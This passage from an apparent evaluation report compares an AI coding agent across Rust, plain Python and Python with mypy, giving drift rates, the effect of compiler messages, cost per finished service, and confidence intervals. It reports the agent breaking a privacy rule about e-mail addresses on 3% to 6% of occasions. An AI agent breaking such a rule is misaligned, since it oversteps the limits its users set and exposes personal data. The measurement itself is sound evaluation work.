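The same data make Rust look 17% better, 11% worse or 50% worse than Python. Only the last difference is statistically clear, and it exaggerates the difficulty of Rust because the agent had to write code that compiled without being told why earlier attempts had failed to compile. The study also had too few failures to settle which language does better with the usual tools. With 213 and 192 failures, it could reliably detect a ratio of about 1.32 or more in either direction, but the Rust-to-Python ratio of 0.83 is equivalent to only 1.2 against Python.

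The messages reduced the drift rate by 25% in Python and 44% in Rust. The interaction, which is the rate ratio in Rust divided by the rate ratio in Python, is 0.74 (0.56 to 0.97), so the messages probably helped more in Rust. This could be because the Rust compiler gives better messages than mypy, or because hiding the messages does more harm when a program must compile before it can run.

The horizon residual for plain Python is log(41/29), or 0.35, with an approximate interval of 0.14 to 0.55. For Rust with full messages, it is log(39/36), or 0.08 (−0.11 to 0.27). The agent performs almost equally well in the two conditions when it starts from reference states, but it completes more projects in Rust in full runs. The reason may be that the Rust compiler exposes faults in the agent's earlier code before they cause problems. The evidence is at most suggestive, because the interval for the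 difference between the residuals runs from about zero to 0.55. The group could test this explanation by repairing the agent's Python code between stages and checking whether the gap closes.

The total cost divided by the number of completed runs is $12.24 for plain Python and $16.00 for Rust with full messages, so a finished service costs 31% more in Rust. The agent also broke the rule about e-mail addresses on 6.0% of occasions in Rust and 3.0% in plain Python. If the occasions were independent, the interval for that difference is 1.2 to 4.8 points, and the difference is clearer than the one in drift between the same two conditions.

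A team choosing between plain Python and Rust would therefore have weak evidence that the agent drifts less in Rust, and stronger evidence that in Rust it costs more and breaks the privacy rule more often. Adding mypy to Python looks like the better choice. It lowers the drift rate from 6.0% to 4.5%, a ratio of 0.75 (0.62 to 0.91), for $14.00 per finished service and with almost no change in how often the agent breaks the rule. The team should still wait for the results from the second harness before relying on these comparisons.
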